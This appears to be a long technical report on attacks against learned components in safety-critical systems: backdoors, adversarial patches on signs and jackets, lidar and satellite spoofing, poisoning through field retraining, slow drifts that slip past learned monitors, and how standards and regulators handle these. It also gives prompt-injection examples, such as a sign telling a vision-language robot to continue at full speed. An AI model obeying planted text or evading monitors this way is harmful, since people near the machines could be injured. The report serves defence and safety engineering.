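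Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93%. When the rule resembled a cryptographic key, both sides' models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

The result concerns reconstructing the rule that triggers a backdoor, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs labelled examples of inputs that trigger it, which the builders probably don't have before the detector enters service. After an accident, investigators might collect some and use them to work out which other inputs would trigger the backdoor.

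Undetectable backdoors may also be hard to use on a machine with a camera, because the attacker has to change the input precisely, and lighting, distance and sensor noise alter every picture. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the signature backdoor less sensitive to such disturbances. An intruder who can write exact pixel values into the camera feed would not need a backdoor, because they could send a picture of an empty floor instead.

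A backdoor that nobody can detect can still be disabled. One way is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which blocks backdoors that rely on small changes to the input. The builders must know roughly how large those changes are, and more noise makes the model less accurate. A second way is for the customer to supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing this proof takes much more computation than the training, and that the approach suits customers who buy only computing power. A manufacturer that also relies on the supplier's expertise would have no agreed procedure to check the work against.

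## Whether manipulated inputs defeat complete systems in operation

Even if the robot cell's builders use clean data, trustworthy suppliers and a model with no backdoor, the detector will still make mistakes that an attacker can look for. Researchers have known for more than ten years that altered inputs can fool a neural network. But a vehicle or machine takes many pictures, may take earlier ones into account, and passes the model's output through other software, so fooling the network does not necessarily make the machine act dangerously.

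### The search for a harmful change

An attacker who manipulates an input leaves the model's parameters θ alone and looks for a change δ to the image x that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise ℓ(θ; x + δ, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Here y is the correct label, such as "person", and the limit ε keeps the change inconspicuous.

Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, and turning any one of them from black to white moves a detector's raw score by 0.001, up or down depending on the pixel. If an attacker changes every pixel by 3% of full brightness, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 3 (100,000 × 0.001 × 0.03). Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by only about 0.01, because most of its effects cancel out. A detector that works well with a noisy camera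 may therefore fail on a change that people can hardly see.

An attacker who prints a pattern on a jacket cannot control every pixel. The pattern covers only part of the picture, although it can be as bold as the printer allows, and it looks different whenever the distance, angle or light changes. The attacker therefore optimises the average result over many simulated views:

maximise the average of ℓ(θ; t(x, p), y) over many transformations t

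where p is the pattern and each t pastes it into the scene at a different size, angle and brightness. Some detail is lost whatever the attacker does. On a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 110-degree view, a sign 75 cm wide covers about 50 pixels at a distance of 10 metres but only 10 pixels at 50 metres.

### False signals and written instructions

An attacker can send a false signal to a sensor instead of altering an object. A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. If the attacker's pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds before the real echo, the lidar reports an object 10 metres too close. A satellite-positioning receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing weak radio signals, and a delay of one microsecond adds about 300 metres. A nearby transmitter can overpower the real signals with imitations and shift the calculated position.

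*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments in which researchers used lasers against traffic-light recognition and made objects appear in or disappear from a lidar's view. Sound and electromagnetic interference can also disturb a camera. *AD²* (2026) describes simulated drives in which disturbing only some of the camera's images made the driving significantly worse.

Prompt injection requires neither special equipment nor an optimised pattern. If a robot takes commands from a vision-language model, an attacker can place a sign in the camera's view stating that the area is empty and the robot should continue at full speed. A scanned letter might contain a similar instruction in faint print, which a hospital's AI assistant would then process. Plain lettering remains readable from many angles, and distance and light cause the attacker less trouble than they would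 with an optimised pattern. Whether the attack causes harm depends on whether the model follows the text and on which commands the rest of the system accepts from the model.

### Traffic signs on real cars

Few attacks succeeded in the first large test on commercial cars, but those that did were completely reliable. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered signs on the roof of a car park. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car. They had no access to the cars' own software, so they developed each attack on two freely available AI models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version.

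Twenty-eight combinations failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. In these tests, success meant that the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, so an attentive driver could still have stopped.

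Wang and colleagues showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the cars still responded to the sign, which they kept in memory until they had passed that place. An attacker therefore needs to succeed only once to make a false sign appear to such a car, but has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise a sign to hide it.

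Suppose a car examines 20 pictures of a sign, and the results are independent. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of pictures must work in all 20 to hide it from the car, which happens only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An attack that makes a false sign appear in 5% of pictures needs to work in only one, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice, successive pictures look alike, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. If all 20 results were the same, the success rates would be 90% and 5%. The real rates should usually lie between 12% and 90% for hiding a sign, and between 5% and 64% for making a false one appear.

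Wang and colleagues used a similar calculation to reassess published attacks, with stretches of road in place of single pictures. One attack hid a printed stop sign in 87% of pictures on average when the attacker knew the model. Its calculated chance of hiding the sign from a car with a memory was 45%, and only 12% if the attacker had to develop it on a different model. A false sign from the same original paper had a 64% chance even on a different model. (That the last two figures match the example is a coincidence.)

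Memory does not fully explain these results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed its stop signs had it. Differences between the cars' software and the freely available models may matter just as much. The cars also drove at 5 mph. At that speed, the last 50 metres take about 22 seconds, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had far more chances to recognise each sign than they would have on a road. Wang and colleagues also did not try to show the cars false signs, an attack that memory should make easier.

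An earlier experiment had a much higher success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to make a car read one speed limit as another. They displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television at various angles and distances, and kept the roughly 100 that a second model misread most reliably. They picked the most promising of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove a car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in Israel. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap.

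This 40% is not the chance that an arbitrary altered sign will work, because most candidates had already dropped out. It also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it, whereas Wang and colleagues would have counted that as a success. Still, an attacker can select signs in the same way and needs only one that works.

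### Complete vehicles

Researchers usually study attacks on a car's driving in simulators, where a collision hurts nobody. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patterns in the path of three driving programs from a public competition. Some patterns fooled a program's model without making the car steer as the attacker intended. In two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, the car steers towards the next point on the planned route if the model's path points too far away from it. The controllers that turn a path into steering commands can also cancel a pattern's effect. Patterns that made a car stop often worked on several programs, but those that made it steer had to suit the particular program.

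Two later studies tried to make the effect last longer. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) disguised a stop-sign pattern as a flower and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts. One T-shirt was too small to affect the car, so they split the pattern between two pedestrians who lined up from the camera's point of view. Sun and colleagues put a screen on the back of a car ahead of the victim car. A rear camera tracked the victim's steering, and software switched between five patterns to keep the victim on the attacker's route.

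Other researchers attacked the choice of path more directly. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, studied planners that choose the path with the best learned score from a fixed list. If a safe path and a dangerous one score similarly, a small change in the image can reverse their order, and these planners have no separate safety check afterwards. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran path-predicting models in a real Audi and altered the data describing the car's motion, its lane and nearby traffic. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tried several attacks on small robot cars, including projecting false lane lines.

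| Study | Vehicle | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four real cars | Stickers that hide signs | 2 of 30 combinations worked, both on one car |
| Morgulis and colleagues | One real car | Altered speed limits | About 40% of preselected signs worked |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Simulation | Pattern on T-shirts | One pedestrian never stopped the car in 10 runs; two stopped it in up to half the runs if they walked along with it, but never if they stood still |
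| Sun and colleagues | Simulation | Screen on the car in front | The victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes |
| Sun and colleagues | Small model car indoors | Phone screen on another model car | In one of two rooms, the victim steered 20.5° left and 13.1° right on average as the pattern changed |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Recorded drives | Faint changes to the camera image | One planner's collision rate rose from 1% to 38% |
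| Bouzidi and colleagues | Recorded drives | Simulated patch on other vehicles | The same planner's rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6% |
| Mohan and colleagues | Real Audi Q8, which the models did not steer | Altered internal data | Predicted end points were wrong by up to about 8 metres |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Robot cars at 1 to 2 metres per second | Projected lane lines | Steering changed, but less than half as much as when the attackers altered the steering commands |

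These results show that an attack can get through a complete driving program, but nobody in these studies made a full-size car drive somewhere dangerous. Sun and colleagues' model car was only told to go straight, so that test shows that an attacker can control its steering but not that they can control a whole journey. In the simulator, heavy rain or reflected sunlight spoiled their attack in three of 14 kinds of weather. One of the two programs they hijacked was a version of TCP, which has a route rule in Wong and colleagues' experiment. The two teams used different versions of the program and the simulator, so it is hard to say whether an attacker can defeat the rule by making constant corrections. The other program, SimLingo, contains a language model, but the screen showed it optimised patterns rather than written instructions, so the result provides little evidence about prompt injection.

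The collision rates from recorded drives are probably too high for a real road, because the recorded traffic cannot brake or swerve to avoid the car. Bouzidi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole model. The increase to 38% also requires an intruder who can write to the camera feed, and such an intruder might have easier ways to attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, altering the steering commands had more effect than altering the images pixel by pixel. Calculating the altered images on the robot car's own computer cut its frame rate by more than two thirds.

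In the robot cell, a person walking the last two metres to the arm appears in about 12 pictures. Suppose the arm stops at the first detection and stays stopped. If a jacket hides its wearer in 90% of pictures and the results are independent, the wearer reaches the arm without triggering a stop 28% of the time. However, the camera always views the same few metres, perhaps under constant light, so a jacket that works in one picture may work in nearly all of them. The attacker also has fewer conditions to prepare for than on a road.

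### False readings in hospitals and plants

Mitra and colleagues examined 15 medical devices with learned components and judged that attackers could send false data to 11 of them. They worked from documents and known vulnerabilities and did not attack the devices, so these attacks are plausible but undemonstrated. Attackers would usually get in through connected equipment. For MammoScreen, software that helps doctors find breast cancer, they would use the server that stores the hospital's images.

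An intruder on that server could alter a scan before the software reads it. The alteration doesn't have to work at different distances or in different light, because the intruder edits the file itself. If the change is faint, a radiologist who examines the same scan may still notice the tumour that the software missed. If the intruder erases the tumour from the scan, both will probably miss it. A hospital that used a vision-language model would also have to consider an instruction written into the scan in letters too faint for the radiologist to notice.

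Insulin dosing allows fewer independent checks on a reading. Suppose a device aims for a blood glucose level of 6 mmol/L, and each unit of insulin lowers the patient's level by 2 mmol/L. If the patient is already at 6 but a false reading shows 16, the device recommends five units, enough to lower the level by 10. A range check would accept the reading, because people with diabetes can reach 16. A limit on how fast readings may change would catch a sudden jump, but if it allowed a rise of 0.2 mmol/L per minute, an attacker could raise the reading from 6 to 16 in 50 minutes. A finger-prick test with an unconnected meter would expose the error.

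In a plant, gradual changes can get past a learned monitor in much the same way. Suppose the monitor has learned how a tank's level depends on the flow in and out, and raises an alarm when the level's rate of change differs from the prediction by at least 1 cm a minute. If an intruder freezes the level reading while the tank fills at 5 cm a minute, the alarm goes off. But if the intruder makes the reading fall behind the true level by only 0.9 cm a minute, no alarm goes off, and after two hours the tank is more than a metre fuller than the display shows. Adding up the flow in and out since the last manual level measurement would reveal the gap, unless the intruder had falsified the flow readings too.

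Small errors can also matter immediately. Mohan and colleagues changed each of the 97 numbers in their data by at most 0.05 (for example, 5 cm in the position of another car) and produced errors of several metres. Limits wide enough to allow ordinary sensor noise might also allow such changes. Some of the altered values, such as the code for an object's type, are normally whole numbers, so a simple check for whole numbers could have caught part of this attack.

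### Training on manipulated inputs

Builders can include the attacker's search in training. For each image, software first looks for a harmful change and then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) within the limit ε ]

If the search takes ten steps per image, training needs about 11 times as much computation, but the finished model runs as fast as before. The model often becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. It also learns to resist mainly the kinds of change used in training, so a detector trained on faint noise may still miss someone wearing a boldly patterned jacket. For the robot cell, the training images would need to show people in many such patterns.

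As with backdoor scanners, a defence that works against existing attacks may fail against the next one. Morgulis and colleagues write that Carlini and Wagner's improved search method broke every defence published before it. The builders should therefore have someone who knows how the defence works try to defeat it.

### Guarantees and their price

A certified bound guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The random noise that can disable some backdoors also provides such a bound, if the builders take the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. For a model that answers only "person" or "empty", the answer "person" is safe against any change smaller than

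R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower limit on how often the model answers "person" under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the model classifies all 100 noisy copies as "person". The builders can then be 95% confident that p is at least 97%, which gives an R of about 0.47. The guarantee does not cover even turning a single pixel of a black-and-white picture from black to white, which is a change of size 1. At 50 milliseconds a copy, the cell's computer would also need five seconds for each picture.

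Another method suits patches better. Like partition-and-vote training, it combines votes, but each vote comes from a separate strip of the picture, so a patch can change only the votes of the strips it touches. But a jacket covers most of the strips that show its wearer, so the attacker can influence most of their votes.

### Filters and alarms

Software can also clean up pictures before they reach the model. Sun and colleagues tested a filter that smooths areas with unusually sharp contrasts, which are typical of optimised patterns. It took 10.7 milliseconds per picture, which is fast enough for a car that processes 20 pictures a second. The filter reduced the attacker's successes from 13 of 14 routes to nine. This is less protection than it seems, because in the four additional failed attacks the car still covered 98 to 99% of the attacker's route. Sun and colleagues estimate that more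 thorough cleaning with a generative model takes about 200 milliseconds per picture. A car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in that time.

*AD²* presents a small model that recognises disturbed camera images and could switch the car to a backup controller, although the switch has not yet been implemented. The tests assumed attackers who knew nothing about the detector. *AD²* argues that evading the detector would take very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns. That may be true of those attacks, but the argument does not apply to printed patterns.

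False alarms limit how sensitive such a detector can be. At ten pictures a second, one false alarm in 1,000 pictures would stop the robot arm 36 times an hour. The builders could require three alarms in a row before the arm stops, which would make needless stops much rarer if the errors were independent. But this would delay the response by 0.2 seconds, and an attack that disturbed only every other picture would not trigger a stop.

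### Comparing sensors

When a system cross-checks different types of sensor, an attacker must falsify several kinds of data at once. If the robot cell had a lidar as well as a camera, the lidar would still detect a solid object where the person wearing the jacket stood. This combination is harder to defeat than two cameras, but Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers misled a camera and a lidar together, or shaped false lidar signals to match what the camera recorded.

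Software can compare satellite positions with wheel movement. If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, the software can reject a jump of 300 metres in one second. A false drift of half a metre per second is harder to distinguish from ordinary error, yet it adds up to 30 metres in a minute. Such drift could affect the route rules that overruled fooled models in the simulator, because they rely on satellite positioning. Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not alter the position data. An attacker who can alter it might use the same rules to steer the car off its route without fooling the model.

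## Whether updates and learning in service restore safety or weaken it

When somebody discovers a jacket that hides its wearer from the camera, or a flaw in the software that handles the camera's images, the builders have to decide how soon to change a system they have already shown to be safe. Security engineers want to correct a known flaw before attackers use it, but safety engineers regard a changed system as unproven until somebody has revalidated it, meaning confirmed again that it does its job in the intended setting.

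The IET wants users to apply security patches regularly, but only in line with the safety policy on re-assuring a changed system. It treats maintenance as potentially high-risk, because somebody may install unauthorised software or a configuration meant for another machine. 24x7 Magazine reports that American makers of medical devices must likewise have a plan to find and address security flaws after sale, but they generally need fresh approval for any change that could significantly affect safety.

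### What a change disturbs

Retraining the detector on crouching people can change how it scores people carrying boxes, because most parameters in a neural network contribute to many different answers. In a hand-written program, by contrast, a programmer who corrects one line can usually trace which other parts depend on it.

Suppose the old detector misses 20 people in the test images and the new one misses 15. The new detector may have found 12 of the people the old one missed, but missed seven the old one found (20 − 12 + 7 = 15). If those seven people are all standing next to the arm, the update may have made the cell more dangerous, so the builders need to compare the two versions image by image.

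A patch that doesn't change the parameters can have a similar effect. If a corrected library resizes pictures slightly differently, a person's score may fall from 0.51 to 0.49, below a threshold of 0.50.

Attackers also have good reason to target the update channel, since one file can replace the detector in every cell a manufacturer has sold. After Ultralytics released its first infected version, the version it released the next day also contained the malicious code, so customers who updated immediately still had it.

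### Patches for equipment with long lives

Known flaws are common in medical equipment. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of more than 960 devices from 117 vendors that found 993 vulnerabilities. Methods of exploiting 160 of them, about one in six, were publicly available, which strengthens the case for patching quickly.

If no patch exists, the owner has to block the attacker's route to the flaw. If patches do exist, a factory can hardly revalidate its equipment for each one. Suppose researchers find 50 flaws a year in software that the robot cell uses, and the factory stops for maintenance twice a year. A patch released at a random time would wait three months on average to be installed. Attackers generally exploit only a small share of known flaws, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

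The builders can sort the flaws by whether an attacker could reach them. A flaw in the image decoder is urgent if other machines can send it pictures, but one in an unused printer driver is not. The builders should have removed that driver before validating the system. A firewall rule may block an attack without any change to the detector's computer. If the communication software runs in its own isolated partition, they can also patch it with much less retesting of the detector.

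Old equipment leaves fewer options for fixing known flaws. Mitra and colleagues describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, approved in 2022, that uses a camera supplied with a computer running Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped routinely supporting in 2020. They also cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities. Both examples show how long known flaws can remain in medical equipment, but neither shows that the need for revalidation caused the delay.

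### Retraining on data from the field

Builders retrain a detector on newer images to correct for drift. CISA and its partners advise plants to keep refining their models with new plant data and to watch for poisoning. In the robot cell, that data comes through the current detector's camera, so anyone in the workshop can contribute to the next model's training data.

How much an attacker can achieve depends on who labels the images. If the detector labels them itself, a jacket that hides its wearer from the detector can poison the next model. Suppose the cell saves one image a second, and the wearer stands in view for half a minute each working day. After 20 days, the new training data contains 600 images that label the wearer as empty floor. The next detector may miss the wearer more reliably, without anyone breaking into the image store.

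Workers can also supply false labels. Suppose they press a "false alarm" button to restart the arm, and the builders use these presses as labels. Someone who enters the cell and presses the button to save time teaches the detector to ignore people. Human annotators who check each picture would correct both kinds of error, but an attacker could still influence which pictures they receive.

Gradual poisoning can get past checks that would catch a sudden change. Suppose the builders reject a month's images if the share labelled empty differs from the previous month's by more than two percentage points. An attacker who raises that share by 1.5 points a month passes every check and raises it by 18 points in a year. Comparing each batch with the original data would reveal the change, but winter light and new uniforms also cause differences.

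The IET therefore wants maintainers to consider what caused the drift before they retrain, since an adversary may be feeding the model biased data. Natural drift often has a cause that the builders can confirm elsewhere, such as a new lamp or a change of season, and it usually affects everyone in the same conditions. Poisoned images may all involve one person, one camera or one account. A careful attacker can make poisoning look like natural drift by starting it alongside a real change, for example on the day the new uniforms arrive. Statistics alone may not distinguish the two in that case, so the builders need to know where each image came from and who labelled it.

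### Learning while in service

Some systems update themselves as they run, which leaves no time for anyone to examine the data. Suppose a monitor learns the normal temperature of a pump bearing from hourly readings:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (reading − old estimate)

Suppose a monitor continually updates its estimate of a bearing's normal temperature and raises an alarm if a reading is more than 5 °C above that estimate. If an intruder reduces the cooling so slowly that the bearing warms by 0.04 °C an hour, the estimate stays about 4 °C below the reading and no alarm sounds. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the bearing is 40 °C hotter. Ordinary wear could go undetected in the same way. A fixed temperature limit that the learning process cannot change would catch both.

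The IET considers learning in operation inconsistent with conventional safety standards, which require an impact assessment and renewed verification and validation before a changed system returns to service. For lower-risk applications, it suggests that a separate monitoring system could learn instead, with no ability to influence operation. Engineers would then reverify and revalidate each change before it reached the operational system. This is in effect ordinary retraining, and if each round of checks takes three weeks, the model can change at most 17 times a year.

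The IET also suggests that builders might relax revalidation as evidence from real use accumulates. Such evidence gives some information about accidental faults but much less about attackers, who can behave normally until the checks are relaxed.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers have planned changes reviewed in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, and suggests setting boundaries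 for any updates that software makes automatically.

One of its hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan is to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a stated margin of the original device's. A version that meets these conditions can go into use. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to claim this ability, because the plan contains no tests for it.

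Several of the FDA's recommendations also help against poisoning. The agency recommends that developers have no access to the test data, that manufacturers consider how to prevent malicious additions and deletions, and that manufacturers not release a version with a test failure they cannot resolve.

The manufacturer also compares each version with both the original and the previous one. If it compared only with the previous version and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 98% to 88%. A comparison with the original, using the same margin, would reject the second update.

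But the FDA approves the method before the future training data exists. A poisoned batch could produce a model that passes every planned test, and the manufacturer could then release it without another outside review. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition of the FDA's guidance, keeps the same basic structure. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says a plan covers cybersecurity validation, monitoring in real use and rollback criteria, among other things.

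A plan is harder to follow when another company controls the model. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that a supplier may update the underlying model after the device has gone on sale. Unless the manufacturer can keep the model at a fixed version, it cannot be sure that the device still uses the model it tested.

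### Trial runs, staged release and rollback

Builders can run a new model beside the old one without letting the new one control anything, a method called shadow deployment. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists it among the FDA's options for confirming how a device performs. In the robot cell, the old detector would keep controlling the arm while engineers examined every case where the two detectors disagreed.

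The trial needs its own computer, because a second model of the same size would use up all the spare capacity on the cell's computer and might delay the first model. Even 4,000 entries without a miss would only show, with 95% confidence, that the new detector misses fewer than about one person in 1,300. People whom both detectors miss would not appear among the disagreements, and a backdoor would stay hidden unless somebody wore its trigger.

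In a staged release, the manufacturer updates a few cells first. If an update causes a visible fault once every 1,000 hours on average, ten cells running continuously for two weeks have about a 97% chance of revealing it. A staged release suits a new model better than an urgent security patch, because the other cells keep the flaw the update was meant to correct during those two weeks.

Signing each update stops an outsider from replacing it on the way to the factory, but old versions have valid signatures too. An attacker could reinstall one to bring back a flaw the builders had corrected. The computer should therefore reject older versions unless two authorised people approve a rollback on site.

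CISA and its partners recommend defining a known good state, so that operators can tell when to restore a system from a backup. The detector's backup has to include its parameters and the matching libraries and threshold. If the builders suspect poisoned field data, they may have to go back several versions, to a model trained before the suspect images arrived.

### One update of the robot cell's detector

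Suppose a worker kneels to pick up a part and notices that the arm keeps moving until she stands up. The builders could handle her report as follows:

1. The factory stops the arm and puts a temporary fence round the cell, with a gate that cuts the power when it opens. The manufacturer warns other customers the same day.
2. The builders replay the recorded images. The detector gives kneeling people in the factory's new grey overalls a score of about 0.35, well below the threshold of 0.50. The signed data records show no unexplained changes, and none of the training images contain grey overalls. Natural drift is the likeliest explanation.
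3. With the arm switched off, they photograph people kneeling in the new overalls under all the workshop's lighting conditions. Two annotators label the pictures independently. A separate team photographs other people for the test and keeps those images from the developers.
4. The builders retrain the detector and compare it with both the original and the current version. It now detects the kneeling people but misses two people carrying boxes whom the current version detects. The builders reject it, add more pictures of people with boxes, and retrain again. The test team uses fresh images for the second attempt, because the developers have learned something from the first test.
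5. The second candidate passes. For two weeks, it runs on a separate computer while the fence remains in place. Engineers review every disagreement with the current detector.
6. Two people approve the release, and the manufacturer signs the complete set of files. On a spare unit, engineers install the update, roll it back and install it again. They then update the cell and push a kneeling dummy in grey overalls towards the arm to check that it actually stops.
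7. The builders revise the safety case, and the manufacturer updates a few other cells before the rest. The factory keeps the previous version, but may return to it only with the fence in place.

This could easily take two months. The fence makes that delay acceptable, and the factory has good reason to keep it afterwards.

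## What standards and regulators ask for

No single set of rules requires all the checks in that update. Some come from standards, which are voluntary unless a law or customer requires them, and others come from regulations, which bind everyone they cover but often state only what a manufacturer must achieve. Many of these documents now mention poisoned data and manipulated inputs, but none of those below specifies how many attacks a learned component must withstand.

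### How much a safety function may rely on AI

The international guidance most relevant to the robot cell is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that gives advice but contains no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels according to how they can affect a safety function:

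- **A1:** the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the AI is part of such a system but makes no automatic decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI only to develop the system. The levels differ in whether the resulting function can decide automatically.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it is needed.
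- **D:** the AI cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two.

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I components under existing safety standards. They need additional methods for Class II, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep-learning models are likely to be Class II or III, although the software libraries that run them can be Class I.

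The robot cell's detector is at level A1 because it decides whether the arm stops. If the detector belongs to Class III, TR 5469 offers no way to justify it. But if the factory installs a hard-wired light curtain and the detector only slows the arm, the builders could argue for level D, where existing safety standards are sufficient whatever the class of the AI. TR 5469 thus gives builders a strong reason to keep safety independent of the learned component. It also allows learning in service only at level D.

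### What the technical report advises about attacks

TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. One kind breaks the software, for instance by overflowing a memory buffer, and the report leaves it to ordinary security standards. The other makes a model compute a wrong answer while the software runs normally, and the report warns that existing standards are not enough to address it.

Its main recommendation is a supervision function that takes over when it detects a safety problem. It also describes training on manipulated inputs and several ways of filtering them, and notes that two of the filters have failed in some cases. Builders who rely on filters should test them against patterns optimised over many simulated views, like the one on the jacket in the robot cell.

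Before choosing a defence, builders should work out how an attack would affect safety, who might carry it out and who would be hurt. The report allows builders to leave out the protection in some cases where an attack could hurt only the attacker. That reasoning is risky in a workplace. A worker who wears the jacket so that the arm won't stop may endanger nobody else, but the employer still has to protect that worker. A colleague could also lend the jacket to somebody who doesn't know what it does.

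Poisoned data gets less attention. The report recommends controlling access to data and recording its provenance. It warns that an outside company that trains the model could tamper with it in a way that still lets it pass the customer's tests. It suggests pruning the model and briefly retraining it on data the customer has protected. This remedy looks weak, because neither method has reliably removed backdoors in experiments.

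### Ladkin's criticism and the next edition

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that TR 5469 describes an arrangement many AI systems don't have, in which a conventional algorithm queries a model that contains knowledge, for example to make a prediction. The robot cell fits this description fairly well because ordinary software compares the detector's score with a threshold.

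Ladkin's counterexample is a flight controller that NASA tested on a modified F-15 in the early 2000s. It was meant to let a pilot fly normally even after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. In such a controller, a neural network helps produce the commands that move the aircraft. Under TR 5469, engineers should handle the algorithm much like conventional software, but here the algorithm contains the network, and a wrong command could cause a crash.

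The report's levels partly address this objection because they don't approve any controller that continues to learn in flight. But the objection also applies to a controller whose training ended before take-off.

Ladkin adds that courts treat such documents as evidence of how the profession views its own practice, even if they only give advice. A manufacturer that ignored the passages on poisoning might therefore have to explain why after an accident.

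Ladkin says little about attackers. Ladkin would like a network to make the same decisions whatever the order of its training data, and cites research on networks that do not. In that research, reordering the data is a form of attack. Someone who controlled only the order of the cell's 50,000 images might influence the detector without changing an image or a label, so signatures on the individual files would not reveal the attack.

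The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is the successor to TR 5469. An earlier plan for a single document ended in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used with existing safety standards. Part 3 gives examples, and ISO/IEC lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. According to the British standards body BSI, its scope includes only "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety. The series is therefore unlikely to specify exactly how the cell's builders should test for a backdoor.

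### Road vehicles

Carmakers have a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its stated scope is AI that performs insufficiently or malfunctions. It covers the component's whole life, including data quality, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. For deliberate attacks, carmakers use the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

Under that standard, engineers list what is worth attacking, consider how an attack could cause damage, and rate the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then estimate how feasible each attack is, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it needs. The standard does not mention data poisoning. Engineers can still include it, since they must consider development as well as the finished car, but the method does not prompt them to check who labelled the training images.

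UN Regulation 155 makes vehicle cybersecurity a legal requirement in the countries that apply it. In the EU, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle and a certificate, valid for at most three years, for how it manages cybersecurity. Before approval, it has to test whether its security measures work. The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite-positioning messages but not poisoned training data, so an approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the car's pedestrian detector for a backdoor.

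### AI security documents

ETSI's baseline AI security standard, EN 304 223, mentions data poisoning and requires developers to test a system's security before they release it. It recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. The standard is voluntary, and it lets developers decide what counts as passing.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also describes defences and their limits. The taxonomy gives engineers a common vocabulary but sets no requirements.

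It would help if standards and regulations used the same terms for these attacks. TR 5469 calls the injection of malicious training data "model poisoning". The EU's AI Act calls this "data poisoning" and uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pretrained components. If a contract excludes "model poisoning", a factory and its supplier could therefore disagree about whether the exclusion applies to falsified training labels.

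### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

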